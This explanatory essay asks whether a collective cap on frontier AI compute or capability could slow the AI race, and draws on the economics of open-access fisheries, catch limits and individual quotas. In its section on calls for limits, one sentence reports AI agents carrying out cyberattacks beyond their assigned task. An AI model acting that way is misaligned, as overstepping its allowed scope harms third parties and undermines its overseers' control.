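# Aggregate caps on frontier AI development: could a collective limit stop the race in time?

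## What an aggregate cap on AI development would be

An aggregate cap on AI development is a single limit that applies collectively to all developers of the most capable AI systems. It may restrict the total computing power they use or the level of capability any of them may reach, and it takes effect when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Researchers, and recently some heads of AI companies, have proposed versions of it to slow a race that the developers say they cannot leave on their own.

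Two of those competitors described the problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a different session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that he too would like more time, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He was talking about a slower timetable rather than a pause. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* shows that the agreement he doubted was with foreign adversaries building the same technology.

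In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When that risk is small relative to the profit from moving ahead, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, so a cap would have to hold back firms that would rather continue. When the risk is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops, so a cap would give each firm the assurance it already wants.

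### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs. Developers use it for serving customers (inference), for research that produces stronger models, and for safety research. These uses share the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

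FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the amount of arithmetic in a training run, the computation that produces a model. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations hardware can perform each second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so ten thousand of them running constantly at peak speed would take about twelve days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would use FLOP to limit training runs and FLOP/s to limit hardware.

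Economists call a situation open access when nobody can keep newcomers out and each entrant decides alone how much to do. Frontier AI is only partly open in this sense, because the chips are expensive and the United States restricts their export. But a company with enough chips can generally start a large training run without asking its rivals or anyone else.

An aggregate cap limits the total amount of AI development across all developers. Suppose three developers each use 30 units of compute a year for frontier training, and a fourth wants to do the same. An aggregate cap of 100 units leaves room for only a third of what the newcomer wants, unless the others give something up. A per-run cap of 30 units, which limits the size of any single training run, would let all four go ahead, as well as a fifth and a sixth. A limit on capability also binds developers collectively, but it does so by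 setting a level that nobody may pass, without limiting the total amount of work.

The trigger is the measured level of compute, capability or risk at which the cap starts to apply.

### What resembles a cap and is not one

One company's pledge binds only that company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Mynavi News (2026), in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, adds that the company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone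 would bring. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the difference between one developer slowing down and a rule for everyone does not depend on them.

A compute threshold in law can look like a cap even when it only triggers extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are substantial and may slow a developer down, but they don't limit how much it can train. A company that meets them may train a model ten times larger, or ten models of the same size, and so may all its competitors.

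Other limits apply to the share of its compute that a company can use for a given purpose. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could make each company devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. A company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the compute it can use for that work. Such a rule would bind every company equally and slow the race, but it would not cap the total compute used to improve capabilities unless somebody also limited the number of chips or kept tightening the percentages.

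### The steps of a working cap

A cap requires six steps to have any effect, and most proposals specify some of them much more definitely than others.

1. Measure. Somebody must know how much compute developers use, or how capable their systems are, including systems they have not released. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company keep a database of all its computing work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), with a record of what each job was for.
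2. Trigger. The parties fix in advance the reading at which the limit starts. The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive slowing at the latest around what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to begin already.
3. Limit. The rule states what developers may no longer do, or how much of it they may do between them.
4. Allocate. If the limit is a total, someone has to divide it among the developers, including those who arrive late. A ceiling on capability, or on the size of a run, avoids this step because the same number applies to all.
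5. Check. Auditors compare what companies report with what their chips actually do. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat; with further measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6 percent.
6. Lift. The parties agree on what would end the cap or raise it, such as a date or a result in safety research.

The order is also chronological. A trigger is of little use if measurement starts only after the alarm, and a limit that nobody can check gives a worried developer no reason to trust its rivals. Part of this preparation can happen before a cap takes effect. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments and companies try out the audits now, before anyone needs them.

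A cap must also specify where it applies, since "all developers" can mean those in one country or those in the whole world. The AI Futures Project defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a given jurisdiction, and it would accept an American limit first and an international one later. An American cap would be a collective limit for American companies, but the Chinese government would see it as one party's restraint.

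### Calls for a collective limit since 2023

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were early to suggest such a cap, in a short May 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They wrote that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the limit, but they did not name a rate.

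Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would prohibit member states from developing AI systems, civilian or military, with more than a fixed amount of compute. Members would review the limit at least once a year, because better methods let developers build dangerous systems with less compute over time. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti and Wasil called this a global compute cap, but in the terms above it is closer to a per-run cap, since it limits how large a system may be and not how many smaller ones developers build. The treaty proposals of 2025, including one by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, kept a ceiling on training runs and added restrictions on research into better methods.

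In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By September more than 1,300 had signed, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This central request was for the means to slow down, mainly the measuring and checking steps, and it set no limit and no date for one.

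In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

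Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with China while keeping their controls on chip exports. Only the second step comes near an aggregate cap, though Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that Altman agreed with the essay's aim and that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warned that government intervention could mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

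The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* contrasts that phrase with legal enforceability. The companies accepted four layers of safety controls and audits, but there are no penalties and, as Gan points out, nothing in the accord addresses how fast the signatories develop AI. A company can keep every promise in it and still develop as fast as its chips allow, so the accord is a collective agreement without a cap. Its audits may prove useful to a later cap.

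On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something much closer to a cap. Developers would commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the proposal, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

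Eight days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into five principles for a law. Three concern risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under the fourth, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Under the fifth, as Mynavi News summarises it, the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security standards. The waiting period is a common rule on speed, since it would apply to every frontier developer. The fifth principle takes effect at a set capability level, but it applies to each model separately, and a developer that meets the standards may continue.

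In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included all relevant parties. That request is fair, because the fear of being overtaken is a much weaker argument against a limit that really binds all developers than against restraint by only some of them. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would also apply to a universal pause.

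No aggregate cap on AI development appears to be in force anywhere, based on news coverage up to the start of December 2026. Some binding limits on compute exist. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It is uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule. The rule also restrains one group of developers for the benefit of another, and does not limit what American companies do with their own chips.

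Working examples of aggregate caps exist only outside AI, and the best known comes from fishing. When a fishery is open to any boat, each crew has reason to keep fishing while the others do. Many governments have responded by setting a total allowable catch, which limits the amount of fish that all boats together may land in a season. It is unclear whether a remedy designed for a stock of fish fits a technology that grows as developers work on it. If it does, the next question is whether a cap that takes effect only after a trigger could do so before the danger it is meant to prevent.

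## How open-access fisheries are depleted and what catch limits did

The economic theory behind catch limits goes back to the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon. A government board employed him in the summer of 1951 to study the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, as Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. He found that the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially, especially in the lobster fishery, but landings had not risen in years. Too many people were sharing the same fish, and most of them were poor.

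Three years later Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation happened because the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the revenue left after paying for boats, fuel and crews, counting what the crews and the capital could have earned elsewhere as a cost. A landowner can keep people off a good field or charge them for using it, but nobody owns a fishing ground, so whenever it yields a surplus, more boats come until the surplus is gone.

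Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made a similar idea famous but gave a different cause. As Karpoff (2021) points out, Hardin blamed the exercise of free will in a world of limited capacity and favored coercive rules as the remedy. Gordon and the economists who followed him blamed the lack of exclusive rights to use the resource. Fisheries policy has tried both remedies, usually a legal limit first and individual rights later.

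### The Gordon–Schaefer model

In Gordon's own equations, the fish population equals its natural maximum minus an amount proportional to the catch. The catch is proportional to the fishing effort and to the population, and the cost is proportional to the effort. The equations do not include time, and they imply that the total catch always rises as more boats join, though each boat adds less than the one before.

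The American biologist Milner B. Schaefer supplied the biology that Gordon's model lacked. Schaefer (1954), *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, set out a law of growth for fish populations, and in 1957 he built it into Gordon's model. Textbooks often reverse this order. *Bioeconomic Models*, a manual chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes Gordon as building on Schaefer. Parent and colleagues read the two men's letters and found that Gordon asked Schaefer for a copy of Schaefer's article a few months after publishing his own. The order matters a little because Schaefer's biology changed a result. In the combined model, adding enough boats makes the total catch fall.

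In modern notation, X is the stock (the tonnes of fish in the sea) and K is the largest stock the sea can support. The stock grows each year by

rX(1 − X/K)

where r is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of room. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, slow again when the sea is nearly full, and fastest at half of K. E boats, each able to take a share q of the stock in a year, together catch

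qEX.

If the catch equals the growth, the stock stays constant. Setting the two expressions equal gives the long-run stock for a fleet of a given size, X = K(1 − qE/r).

Now add money. With a price p per unit of fish and a cost c per boat-year, each boat earns pqX and spends c. Boats enter while pqX is greater than c and leave when it is smaller, so under open access the stock settles at

X = c/(pq).

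In this result, the stock that open access leaves behind depends only on the price of fish, the cost of fishing and the quality of the gear, not on r or K. A higher price or better gear leaves fewer fish. How fast the fish breed does affect how many boats the fishery can support.

Suppose the stock's intrinsic growth rate r is 0.4 a year, its carrying capacity K is 1,000 kilotonnes, and the catchability q is 0.001 per boat-year. Fish sell for $2 million per kilotonne, and a boat costs $0.4 million a year. The open-access stock is then 0.4/(2 × 0.001), or 200 kilotonnes, and it takes 320 boats to hold it there. With E boats, the fleet's yearly profit is 1.6E − E²/200 million dollars, which is greatest at 160 boats and zero at 320.

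| | Boats | Stock (kilotonnes) | Yearly catch (kilotonnes) | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable fishery | 160 | 600 | 96 | $192m | $64m | $128m |
| Largest sustainable catch | 200 | 500 | 100 | $200m | $80m | $120m |
| Open access | 320 | 200 | 64 | $128m | $128m | $0 |

The open-access fleet thus has twice as many boats as the most profitable fishery but catches a third less fish. The fleet always doubles in this model, while the other figures depend on the numbers chosen.

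The fleet grows past 160 boats because joining is still profitable for each newcomer. At 160, each boat catches 0.6 kilotonnes a year and clears $0.8 million, and a newcomer can expect almost as much. But once the stock has adjusted, the 161st boat raises the whole fleet's annual catch by only about 0.2 kilotonnes, worth slightly less than the boat costs to run. The other two thirds of its catch are fish that the first 160 boats would have caught. Entry remains profitable even beyond 200 boats, when each new boat reduces the total catch.

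Real fleets don't reach this equilibrium smoothly. The FAO chapter describes a larger fishery in which boats enter or leave in proportion to profits. Profits should disappear there at 578 boats, but the fleet keeps growing. Once it passes about 630 boats, catches and revenues start falling and some owners leave. The fishery takes about 50 years to settle.

The model also assumes that prices, costs and technology stay constant, that the stock responds at once to any change in fishing, and that the fishermen have no foresight and no dealings with one another. Bromley, an early critic, rejected the claim that a common-property fishery must always be overexploited in *Economic Efficiency in Common Property Natural Resource Use*. Later work, summarised in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), supports him to some extent. In models that run over many periods,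 a group of users who care enough about the future can keep a shared stock healthy without an owner, and Elinor Ostrom documented communities that did so through monitoring and graduated penalties. Those communities could watch and punish their members, which is hard to do with a fleet that anyone may join.

### How scarcity slows fishing, and when it doesn't

In the example, open access leaves 200 kilotonnes of fish in the sea because scarce fish are expensive to catch. With a full stock of 1,000 kilotonnes, landing one kilotonne costs $0.4 million. At 600 it costs about $0.67 million, and at 200 it costs $2 million, which equals the price, so fishermen no longer make a profit. At 100 it would cost $4 million, so nobody would fish.

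This brake fails if fish stay easy to find as they become rare. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, gives the example of the Peruvian anchovy, which swims in dense schools. A crew that finds a school can fill its nets whether there are a thousand schools left or ten, so the cost per tonne may stay low almost until the last catch. Under open access, boats will keep fishing if the price still exceeds the unit cost of harvesting as the stock shrinks towards zero, a condition Sinn takes from the mathematician Colin Clark and the economist Gordon Munro.

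A species can die out even when rising costs make fishing it unprofitable. Many animals need a minimum number to breed successfully or to survive a bad year. If the species in the example needed 250 kilotonnes, a fleet that stops only at 200 would push it past the point of recovery. The FAO chapter therefore limits the model's prediction of survival to species whose open-access stock lies above such a threshold.

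Prices can also contribute to extinction. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) uses sharks and the North American buffalo as its two main cases. In earlier work on the buffalo, Taylor traced the slaughter of the 1870s to a new method of tanning the hides and to European demand. The European leather market was so large that the price did not collapse when the supply of hides surged, so hunters had no reason to stop early. The great herds were gone within little more than a decade.

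In 1973 Clark raised a more awkward possibility, that even a single owner might choose to wipe out a species. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his complaint that economists had concentrated on competition between fishermen and overlooked what a corporate owner would do. In his argument, fish are an investment. A tonne left in the sea adds r(1 − 2X/K) tonnes to next year's growth, while a tonne sold earns interest in the bank. If fishing costs almost nothing, the owner keeps selling fish until the two returns are equal. If the interest rate is higher than r, they are never equal, so the owner sells every fish. In the example, the interest rate would have to reach 40 percent for that to happen, but for a whale population that grows by at most 5 percent a year, an ordinary business return would be high enough.

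Clark's logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on what fishing costs. With the costs in the example, an owner who discounts future profits at 5 percent a year would keep about 560 kilotonnes of fish in the sea, more than the 500 that give the maximum sustained catch. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) made a similar reply to Clark in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, calculating the most profitable stock for four very different fisheries, including the long-lived and slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, it was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustained catch. Extinction for profit is therefore a real danger for some species, but these four fisheries show that slow growth alone doesn't make it the rule.

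### Total allowable catches and harvest control rules

To set a total allowable catch, or TAC, scientists estimate the stock and the regulator chooses what share of it the fleet may take. The regulator closes the fishery once the boats' combined landings reach the TAC. In the example, a regulator who wants the most profitable fishery would set the TAC at 96 kilotonnes, which is 16 percent of the 600-kilotonne stock.

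The catch limit is safe only as long as the stock stays near 600. In the model, a stock of 400 also grows by 96 kilotonnes a year, and any smaller stock grows by less. Suppose a few cold winters reduce the stock to 350 and the regulator doesn't change the limit. The stock now grows by 91 kilotonnes a year while the boats take 96. The smaller stock grows by even less the next year, so the gap widens until the fish are gone, even though every boat obeys a limit that was sustainable at 600.

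Harvest control rules deal with this problem by setting in advance how the catch will depend on the stock. The International Pacific Halibut Commission, set up by Canada and the United States in 1923, adopted one of the simplest. The fleet may fish at the normal rate while the spawning stock is above 30 percent of its unfished size. Below that, the rate falls linearly, reaching zero at 20 percent. If we treat the whole stock in the example as spawners, the rule would permit a catch of 48 kilotonnes at a stock of 300 but only 20 at a stock of 250, where the fish grow by 75. The fishery would close at 200, the level at which open access would have left the stock. Without fishing, the stock would need about four and a half years to recover from 200 to 600.

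The advantage of such a rule is mostly political. Fishermen and ministers agree on it while the stock is healthy, so nobody has to win an argument for cuts in the middle of a bad season. But the rule depends on an estimate of the stock. If scientists believe there are 600 kilotonnes of fish when there are really 300, the rule will keep allowing a catch of 96 kilotonnes and never trigger cuts.

Governments have usually introduced limits after a fishery had grown large. The ban on commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, agreed before any such fishing began, is a rare exception. McCay (2024), in *Enclosing the Fishery Commons*, describes the high seas beyond national jurisdiction as still open access and the international institutions that govern them as very modestly effective. She rates the national and local bodies closer to shore similarly.

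### The race to fish

A TAC protects the fish but does not stop the fleet from growing. The fish belong to whoever lands them first, and a healthy stock attracts more boats. In 1997 the economists Frances Homans and James Wilen called this regulated open access. In their model, a regulator sets the length of the season so that the fleet catches the TAC and no more, while owners decide how much fishing power to bring. As more boats arrive, the regulator has to shorten the season, and boats keep coming until no profit is left.

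Suppose the regulator in the example holds the stock at 600 kilotonnes and the catch at 96 kilotonnes, worth $192 million, and a boat costs its owner $0.4 million a year however many days it spends at sea. The catch can then pay for 480 boats before profits disappear. That fleet lands the whole TAC in four months and stays in harbour for the rest of the year. The limit has saved the stock, but the fleet is 50% larger than the 320 boats of unregulated fishing because there are now more fish to race for.

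Homans and Wilen fitted their model to data from the North Pacific halibut fishery and found the same pattern, with more fish and larger catches than under pure open access but also more fishing power. The extra fishing power wastes less money if fuel and wages make up most of a boat's costs, since a boat that stays in harbour saves them.

#### Antarctic whaling

After the Second World War, the whaling nations set a single catch limit for the whole Antarctic, without dividing it among countries or companies. The limit was at first 16,000 "blue whale units" a season, with one unit equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The expeditions reported their catches every week to a bureau in Sandefjord, Norway, which worked out when they would reach the limit and announced the closing date.

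Crews called the result the whaling Olympics. Companies bought more and faster catcher boats, and the catcher fleet roughly doubled within a few years. The season lasted about four months in 1946–47, but by the early 1950s the expeditions used up the limit in about two.

The race was expensive, but the limit itself did more harm. The whaling nations had set it without a sound estimate of how many whales the stocks could replace, and they lowered it only slightly in the 1950s as whales became scarcer. The unit made matters worse for the largest species. A blue whale gave as much oil as two fin whales for one chase, so gunners took it whenever they saw it. In Gordon's model, boats stay home once the catch is too scarce to cover their costs. That check no longer protected blue whales, which needed it most, because income from fin whales by then covered the cost of most expeditions.

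In 1962 the five countries still whaling in the Antarctic divided the total catch limit among themselves. This ended much of the race between them, but the 1963–64 limit of 10,000 units did not restrain the fleets, which could find only about 8,400. Soviet fleets also killed tens of thousands of whales that they never reported. Trevor Branch and two colleagues estimated in 2004 that Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 before whaling to roughly 360 in the early 1970s.

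#### Pacific halibut

The halibut fishery off Alaska had a much better catch limit, but boats raced just as fiercely. The commission's scientists set a cautious total, and the stock held up reasonably well. The season lasted for months in the early 1970s, but by the early 1990s the fleet caught the year's halibut in the main fishing areas in two or three 24-hour openings.

Crews fished through the night and in storms, because missing an opening meant losing a large part of the year's income. They set more lines than they could haul back in time, and the abandoned hooks kept killing fish. Processors froze most of the catch, since nobody could sell a year's supply of fresh halibut in a week.

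In 1995 the US government gave halibut vessel owners individual quotas, which were fixed shares of the total catch based on their past landings. Owners could sell these quotas within certain limits. The season grew from a few days to about eight months. The number of vessels fishing for halibut fell from more than 3,000 in 1994 to around 2,000 in 1995, and it fell further in later years. Crews could wait for better weather, and customers could buy fresh fish for most of the year.

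The quotas changed who fished and when, but the commission still set the total catch. Despite the quotas, the halibut stock declined for more than a decade from the late 1990s. The commission's scientists linked the decline to slower growth and fewer young fish. Quota owners can't prevent these changes, though having a secure share may make it easier for them to accept the catch cuts that follow.

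### Northern cod and a limit set too high

Scientists studied the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, the catch was legally limited, and from the 1980s the companies running offshore trawlers had their own quotas. Foreign fleets had driven the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977. The government then aimed to limit the catch to roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, which should have let the cod recover.

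The scientists, however, badly overestimated the stock. One of their main indicators was the amount that trawlers caught per hour of fishing. According to the FAO chapter, the standard model assumes that the catch per unit of effort rises and falls with the number of fish, but this assumption often fails because technology improves and fish are not spread evenly. Off Newfoundland, the trawlers got better at finding cod, and the remaining cod gathered in fewer places, where the trawlers found them, so the catch per hour stayed high as the stock shrank. Inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come to the coast, complained from the early 1980s that fewer were arriving.

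By the late 1980s the fleet was taking more than twice the intended share. In 1989 the scientists revised their estimates and calculated that the usual policy would permit about 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister feared the effect on jobs and set the limit at 235,000. He and his successors lowered it in small steps over the next two years, but each new limit was still well above what the stock could sustain.

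In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. *Three Pillars of Fisheries* (2014) attributes the closure to "too many vessels, chasing too few fish". The closure was supposed to last two years, but Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

Some researchers attributed much of the collapse to cold water. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers examined that explanation in 1994 and concluded that overfishing was enough to explain the collapse. Whatever the cause, the cod fishery shows two weaknesses of a TAC. The stock estimate was wrong for most of the 1980s, and when it improved, the people in charge did not want to act on it. A binding harvest control rule would have helped with the second problem but done little about the first.

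### What individual quotas achieved

We can't tell from single cases whether individual quotas generally protect fish stocks. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham attempted a broader test, using catch records from more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum. By 2003, the 121 fisheries that had introduced tradable individual quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. The researchers also estimated that if every fishery had adopted such quotas from 1970, 9 percent would have collapsed by 2003, rather than the actual 27 percent.

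This is encouraging, but catches are a rough measure of the state of a fishery. They can fall because fish disappear, because a regulator protects them or because demand drops. The countries that adopted quotas early, such as New Zealand and Iceland, also had relatively good science and enforcement. Costello and his colleagues compared fisheries of similar regions and species to allow for some of this, but nobody assigned the quotas at random. In 2009 Cindy Chu examined 20 stocks directly and found more mixed results. After individual quotas came in, 12 improved and 8 continued to decline.

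Individual quotas also nearly always come with a firm total allowable catch and closer monitoring of landings, so part of the benefit that researchers credit to the quotas may come from enforcing the overall limit.

The evidence on racing is stronger. In a 2017 study, Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith examined 39 American fisheries that had introduced catch shares, a broader term for systems that give each participant a secure part of the total catch. They compared each fishery, before and after the change, with a similar one that had kept its rules. Catch shares spread fishing over a longer season, both in a pooled estimate and when the results of the separate pairs were combined. This design accounts much better for events that affect all fisheries, such as a change in fuel prices. It also directly measures the timing of fishing, which individual quotas are supposed to change,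 but not whether fish stocks improved.

Many objections to catch shares concern fairness. Governments have mostly given the shares free to existing boat owners, in proportion to past catches. Choices' *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy* attacks this as a "free gift" of public property, blames Gordon's paper for starting the confusion, and criticises the large environmental organisations for supporting it. McCay notes that the open-access argument has been a well-known justification for enclosing the sea. Owners who receive free shares can sell them at a high price, while the next generation of fishermen has to buy shares to enter the fishery. Crews lose jobs when fleets shrink, and small harbours lose boats when larger companies buy up the quota.

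Quotas also create a practical problem when they count only the fish landed, because fishermen then have a reason to throw small or damaged fish overboard and fill the quota with better ones. Most of the discarded fish die, and the official figures omit them unless an observer or a camera is on board.

Some of these problems come from the way governments hand out the shares. Governments could instead auction the quota, limit how much one company may hold, or give shares to communities. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn wrote of "individual or community harvesting rights", because either kind lets the people who accept a smaller catch today benefit when the stock recovers. Since 1992 Alaska has set aside part of the Bering Sea catch for villages on its western coast. But all these schemes still have to settle who gets what, and more people have a claim the longer a race has gone on.

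### Limits on boats and gear

Counting fish is laborious, so many governments have instead limited the number of licences, the length of boats, the size of nets or the number of days at sea. An official in the harbour can check most of these limits without weighing the catch or surveying the stock.

Fishermen respond by improving whatever the rule doesn't restrict. In Alaska's Bristol Bay salmon fishery, the government prohibited motorboats until 1951 and still limits boats to 32 feet in length. Owners have since built boats within that limit that are far wider, deeper and more powerful than the old ones. Economists call this capital stuffing. It also happened in British Columbia's salmon fishery after 1968, when the authorities restricted the number of licences and the owners who kept theirs invested in bigger vessels and better equipment.

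Even without such rules, boats become better at catching fish as they adopt equipment such as echo sounders, satellite navigation and stronger nets. Maria Lourdes Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies of this technological creep in 2019 and estimated that a vessel's fishing power grows by around 2 percent a year over the long run, which doubles it in about 35 years. Studies of short periods tended to give higher rates, perhaps because researchers like to measure a new device just when it is spreading, so a single figure for all fleets is only a rough guide.

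A TAC is less exposed to this creep because it counts the fish that boats land. Better boats will still shorten the race, though, and can mislead the scientists who set the limit, as happened with the cod. Copeland and Taylor's more general theory, in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, is that whether management succeeds depends partly on how the regulator's power to enforce compares with the fleet's capacity to harvest. A change in technology or prices can therefore shift a well-managed resource into a worse regime.

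Suppose the government in the worked example licenses the right number of boats at the start, 160, which leaves 600 kilotonnes of fish in the sea, and never issues another licence. If each boat's fishing power grows 2 percent a year, after 35 years those 160 boats fish as hard as 320 did at the start, and the stock has fallen to 200 kilotonnes, the same as under open access at the beginning. The boats still earn $64 million a year between them, so their owners have no reason to fish less. To keep the stock at 600 kilotonnes, the government would have had to retire half the fleet over those 35 years.

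## Where AI development differs from a fishery

A boat that lands a tonne of cod leaves a tonne less for the other boats. A developer that trains a stronger model may take customers from its rivals, but it does not reduce their capability. It often increases their capability, because they can copy its methods once they find out about them.

Fishing also gets more expensive as the stock shrinks, which is why an open-access fleet eventually stops growing. AI research may get easier as it advances, because stronger models help to build their successors. Gan models a takeoff period that runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start, and that compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, the first half of the advance takes about 15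 months at full speed and the second half about 3, the reverse of the usual pattern in a fishery.

| | Open-access fishery | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one party's gain on the others | Fewer fish to catch | Fewer customers, but methods to copy |
| Cost of the next step | Rises as the stock shrinks | May fall as models help with research |
| What stops the race without a rule | Fishing no longer pays | Nothing certain, though shortages of chips and power may slow it |
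| Warning signs | Smaller catches, unless better gear hides the decline | Possibly none in sales or performance |
| After a disaster | The stock may recover | The loss may be permanent |

The lack of warning signs also affects who would ask for a cap. A participant in the online discussion *AI development is a tragedy of the commons* notes that overfishing eventually hurts the other fishermen, while a more powerful AI probably benefits its users up to some critical point. Until then, most people at risk have reason to welcome each new model.

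### The payoff tables

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) puts some of these differences into tables. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Each table ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for you, the others and humanity, in that order. Holding back means fishing sustainably or, for AGI, not racing.

| | Fishing, short run | Fishing, long run | AGI, short and long run |
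|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds back | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Only you hold back | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Only the others hold back | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| Nobody holds back | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

Game theorists call short-run fishing a prisoner's dilemma. You do better by overfishing whatever the others do, so everyone overfishes and gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if everyone held back. In the long run, according to the essay, fishing becomes a stag hunt, in which you still need to trust the others, but restraint is your best choice if they show it too. The essay ranks the outcomes of climate change in the same way as those of fishing.

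Two developers racing towards AGI rank their outcomes exactly as the fishermen do in the short run. The essay gives three reasons why these rankings don't come to favour restraint over time. Overfishing leaves less for a cheat to catch, but a lead in AI may grow. The first developer to reach AGI may also win permanently, whereas fishermen meet again every season. Finally, rivals can't easily see each other's capabilities or safety failures, while everyone can see a fishery collapse.

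The essay is too optimistic about fishing. Scarce fish make cheating less profitable, but under open access the fleet stays too large and makes no profit. If a regulator rebuilds the stock, an extra boat becomes profitable again, so owners are again tempted to cheat. Restraint becomes their best choice only when someone also monitors the boats and punishes cheats, or gives owners secure shares of the catch.

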